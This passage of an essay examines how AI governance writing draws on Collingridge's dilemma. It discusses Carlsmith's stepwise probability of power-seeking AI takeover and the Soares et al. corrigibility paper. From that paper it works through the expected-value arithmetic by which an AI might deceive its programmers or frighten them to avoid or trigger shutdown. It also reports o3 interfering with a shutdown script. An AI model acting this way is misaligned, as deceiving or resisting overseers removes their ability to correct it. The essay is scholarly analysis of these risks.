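*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* comes closest to being an exception. Eguiluz and his co-authors explain that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, that he wanted governance to adapt to new evidence, and that the problem arises from human decisions and institutions. This outline is fair, but it mainly calls for adaptable law, whereas Collingridge also wanted people to choose technologies that are themselves easy to change.

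In *The Moral Check*, Amin and his colleagues cite Genus and Stirling's article only for the dilemma, even though Genus and Stirling complain in it that people cite Collingridge for nothing else. *Ethical Assurance* recommends accepting that some effects are unforeseeable and leaving time to return to an earlier stage of a project. Collingridge would have liked both recommendations, but the paper does not connect either of them with him.

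Croy's 1996 article on computer tutors is a better exception, but none of these eight works shows any sign of its influence.

### Probabilities instead of ignorance

Collingridge thought that ignorance rules out probabilities for most choices about new technologies. Many people who work on AI safety assign them anyway. One of the most careful attempts is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He divided the question into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

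1. People are able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically in the world (65 per cent).
2. They have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the dangerous systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 per cent).
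6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The method has advantages. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny has to say which step they find unlikely, and two people who disagree can find out where they differ. Refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgement, because a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were low. People have long discussed machines escaping human control, so this outcome is a known possibility.

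But small mistakes change the answer a lot. Lowering each figure by ten percentage points gives 1.6 per cent. Raising each by ten points, with the last step capped at 100, gives nearly 13 per cent. Few people could honestly claim to know the chance of step 4 to within ten points, so a policy that depended on whether the risk was above 5 per cent would depend on guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count, no established theory to calculate from, and no good way to test forecasters on something so rare. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge made a related objection, that combining different kinds of doubt into one probability hides how little anybody knows.

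Scoring forecasters doesn't solve this problem. *The Moral Check* recommends checking forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an 80 per cent chance to something that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and lower scores are better. The score rewards honesty about risks that somebody thought to ask about, but it doesn't help with questions that nobody asks, as happened with CFCs and the ozone layer.

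Research on other technologies shows the same habit more plainly. In *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025) respond to the dilemma in quantum computing with an imagined "Quantum Risk Simulator". It would replace fixed risk scores with probability distributions, update them as results came in, and measure uncertainty from randomness in the system, gaps in knowledge, and errors in the simulator's own model. They offer it as a blueprint for other technologies, including AI. They criticise the AI Act for assuming that people can calculate risks in advance, and Collingridge would have agreed. But a probability distribution also requires a list of possible outcomes. Meckel and colleagues accept that no simulation can predict everything, and want an oversight board and regular reviews to guard against false confidence.

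*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers early prediction as a way out of the dilemma. It proposes using behavioural science experiments to study technologies that do not exist yet, to find out which futures are likely without regulation and which rules people would accept. Collingridge expected this strategy to fail. It might still reveal something useful, because many harms depend on how people react, and researchers can observe first reactions in a laboratory, though not what happens after people have lived with a technology for ten years.

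The neglect of ignorance matters less for AI risks that people have discussed for decades than for those nobody has named. A rough probability for a familiar risk is better than nothing if people remember how rough it is. Probabilities don't help with unnamed risks, but Collingridge's advice to keep options open still applies to them.

### Politics reduced to timing

*The Sentience Readiness Index* describes the dilemma as a "fundamental timing problem", and most of the other works treat it the same way. If timing were the whole problem, governments could solve it by acting at the right moment. Collingridge thought governments also had to deal with the people who benefit from an inflexible technology, the experts who work for them, and the competition that leads everyone to back the same option.

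AI data centres show what his fuller account could add. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the risk of under-investing in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. Collingridge's electricity planners reasoned in much the same way when they chose a generous forecast. The rest of the hedging circle may follow. Once a company has the computing power, it has a reason to put AI into search engines, email and office software, whether or not customers asked for it. Use then grows, and the original forecast seems to have been right. The comparison isn't exact, because the electricity planners faced much less competition, and shareholders can punish a company for wasting money. Still, somebody who knows only the dilemma would have no reason to look for a forecast that helps to make itself come true.

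Genus and Stirling think Collingridge's approach also implies that governments should not favour particular technologies with subsidies or tax allowances, because doing so narrows the choice too soon. More than thirty American states give tax breaks to data centres. These tax breaks probably do more to entrench the current kind of AI than passing a safety law late would, but people who see AI governance as a question of when to regulate models may easily overlook them.

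Writers on AI do discuss politics, but they draw on other sources for it. Clarke and Whittlestone, for example, list lobbying alongside the dilemma rather than as part of it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* takes its account of regulatory capture from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it regulates. A firm can gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. The paper adds that capture doesn't require corruption, since regulators may depend on an industry's expertise or hope to work for it later.

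*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) keeps the idea of early flexibility together with the politics, but takes both from Winner rather than Collingridge. It examines US hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, chosen because they came early. It quotes Winner's 1980 claim that "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made," which is close to the control horn of the dilemma. It then investigates how the ways people talked about AI in the hearings supported existing power arrangements, including the industry's use of information and expertise that legislators lacked.

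The main loss is therefore the connection between timing and capture. Someone can read about timing under Collingridge's name and about capture under Stigler's without learning that Collingridge thought the two belonged together.

Democratic accountability may have been the first part of Collingridge's politics to disappear. According to Genus and Stirling, responsible innovation deals mostly with scientists, funders, policymakers and firms, and ordinary citizens come second or even third. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* has a still narrower focus, concluding that developers should have the most responsibility for changes in the early stages because they are the ones able to make them. This is sensible as far as it goes, and the paper adds that developers should not have to fear the consequences of speaking up. But Collingridge thought experts tend to serve the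 organisations that employ them, so he would have wanted somebody outside the company to have a say too.

### Two meanings of "corrigible"

The word "corrigible" is common in AI safety, where it describes a machine rather than a decision. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They require at least four things:

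1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

A machine might resist correction even if it doesn't fear being turned off. If it chooses whatever action has the highest expected value according to some goal, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off or changing that goal, because it would usually achieve less of the goal in either case.

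The obvious solution is to reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but Soares and colleagues show that this is harder than it looks. In an invented example, the system's normal task is worth 10 points to it, and shutting down on request is worth *c* points. If it behaves normally, there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the button. It can also deceive them, which reduces the chance to 10 per cent but uses up effort, so that the task is worth only 9. The expected values are:

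- Behaving normally: (0.5 × 10) + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*
- Deceiving the programmers: (0.9 × 9) + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

Deception has the higher value whenever *c* is below 7.75. Making *c* too large creates the opposite problem. If the system could spend one point of effort to raise the chance of a shutdown to 90 per cent, perhaps by frightening its programmers, it would do so whenever *c* was above 10.25. The safe range lies between these two values and shrinks towards exactly 10 as manipulation takes less effort.

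One proposal is to make the system indifferent to shutdown by continually adjusting the reward for shutting down to equal what the system expects from carrying on. Soares and colleagues found two faults in this. First, the system will not give up even a little reward to make sure that any machines it builds also obey the shutdown button, because it expects the adjustment to make up for whatever it loses if someone presses the button. Second, the system has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad news. In their example, it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, it carries on only after heads. The reward for shutting down therefore rises to 10, and so does the expected value of building the arm. They concluded that the problem was still wide open. Other researchers have since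 published designs that meet more of the conditions under certain assumptions, though they disagree about how much the proofs cover.

The problem has now appeared in experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes interfered with a shutdown script, even in some runs where its instructions were to allow the shutdown.

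One kind of corrigibility can exist without the other. If an obedient AI system ran the payments of every bank in a country, its operators could switch it off in a second, but people could not buy food the next day, so the decision to rely on it would not be corrigible in Collingridge's sense. If a disobedient system ran on an isolated computer and did no useful work, a technician could unplug it without disrupting anything, so the decision to build it would be highly corrigible. GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT in 2025 resembles the first case, because the resistance to its removal came from customers.

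They also differ over who does the correcting. Soares and colleagues write about "programmers", which was reasonable in a paper on how a machine reasons. Collingridge wanted the people who suffer from a mistake to have a veto. The difference matters more as AI systems become more capable. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI safety researcher Max Harms argues that the only safe design for a very general AI system is one that defers entirely to its human operators and has no views on how the world ought to be. This might prevent a machine from taking over. But if a company or government with bad aims operated such a system, it would carry out those aims without the objections that human employees might raise, and everybody else could find the operators much harder to correct.

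The two ideas are closest in their attitude to error. Soares and colleagues say they would ideally want a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", and Collingridge asked much the same of planners and ministers. But the paper models its machine as an agent that assigns a probability to every observation and maximises expected value, and Collingridge distrusted the confidence of that kind of decision-maker.

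No published account appears to connect the two uses of the word. Soares and colleagues do not explain where they got it, and none of the eight works in their reference list is by Collingridge or Popper. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the report, presents corrigibility as a new problem area that the researchers had named themselves. The name came from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. In May 2014 he suggested "corrigible reasoning" in a comment on one of Yudkowsky's Facebook posts, with what looks like a dictionary definition, "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed". Yudkowsky, one of the paper's four authors, later remembered inventing the word himself, but credited Miles after seeing the comment. Someone involved may have met the word in philosophy, where it is fairly common, but a dictionary is enough to explain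 the choice.

### Does the loss matter?

People can use an idea well without its author's whole theory. A researcher who wants to explain in one sentence why new technologies are hard to regulate doesn't need the hedging circle. This is a good defence of Clarke and Whittlestone, for whom the dilemma is one item in a list, and of *Architecture Without an Architect?*, which uses it to introduce the question of when to act. It is a weaker defence of writers who use the dilemma to justify a remedy. Anyone who proposes to escape it with better forecasts should at least know that Collingridge considered this and gave reasons for thinking it would fail.

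AI writers have also arrived at similar ideas independently. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". One of his examples is the American Constitution, which was amended eleven times in its first six years but only once in the last fifty. He compares society to molten glass, which can be blown into many shapes until it cools. He worries that advanced AI could fix one set of values in place for an extremely long time, and recommends keeping options open so that people can continue to discover their moral mistakes.

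Much of this could have come from Collingridge, especially the last point. But MacAskill is writing about values and institutions over centuries, whereas Collingridge was thinking of power stations and cars. MacAskill also reasons from expected value, so he treats a rare early chance to shape the future as especially valuable, even when the odds of success are low. Collingridge would have asked what happens if the people who take that chance are wrong. If-then commitments, which tie safeguards to test results, are another remedy that AI writers developed without relying on Collingridge.

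Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge himself never explains how to decide in advance who counts as affected by a technology, how to bring those people into the decision, or how to give them any influence over more powerful groups. These gaps would be serious for AI, because the people affected by a chatbot include its users, workers whose jobs it changes, authors whose books it was trained on, and people in countries that have no say over the company. If each group had a veto, nobody could release anything. If Rost is right to take AI sentience seriously, those affected might even include AI systems.

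Collingridge also hoped that appealing to shared "background values" might reconcile experts who disagree. Genus and Stirling reply that people usually dispute those values too. This seems right about AI, where some of the most bitter arguments are about how much weight to give present discrimination compared with a catastrophe that may never happen.

The other gap, already exposed by climate change, is how to make changes that have to be large and fast. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Losses could spread through the market so quickly that regulators might have to intervene on limited information, before most of the harm appeared. By the time they knew more, intervention might no longer work. Because so many firms would be using the tool, the paper suggests that human oversight may be too slow and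 automated oversight may become necessary, despite its risks. Automated oversight would give regulators the speed that small steps lack, but they would then depend on a second technology whose mistakes they would also have to find and correct.
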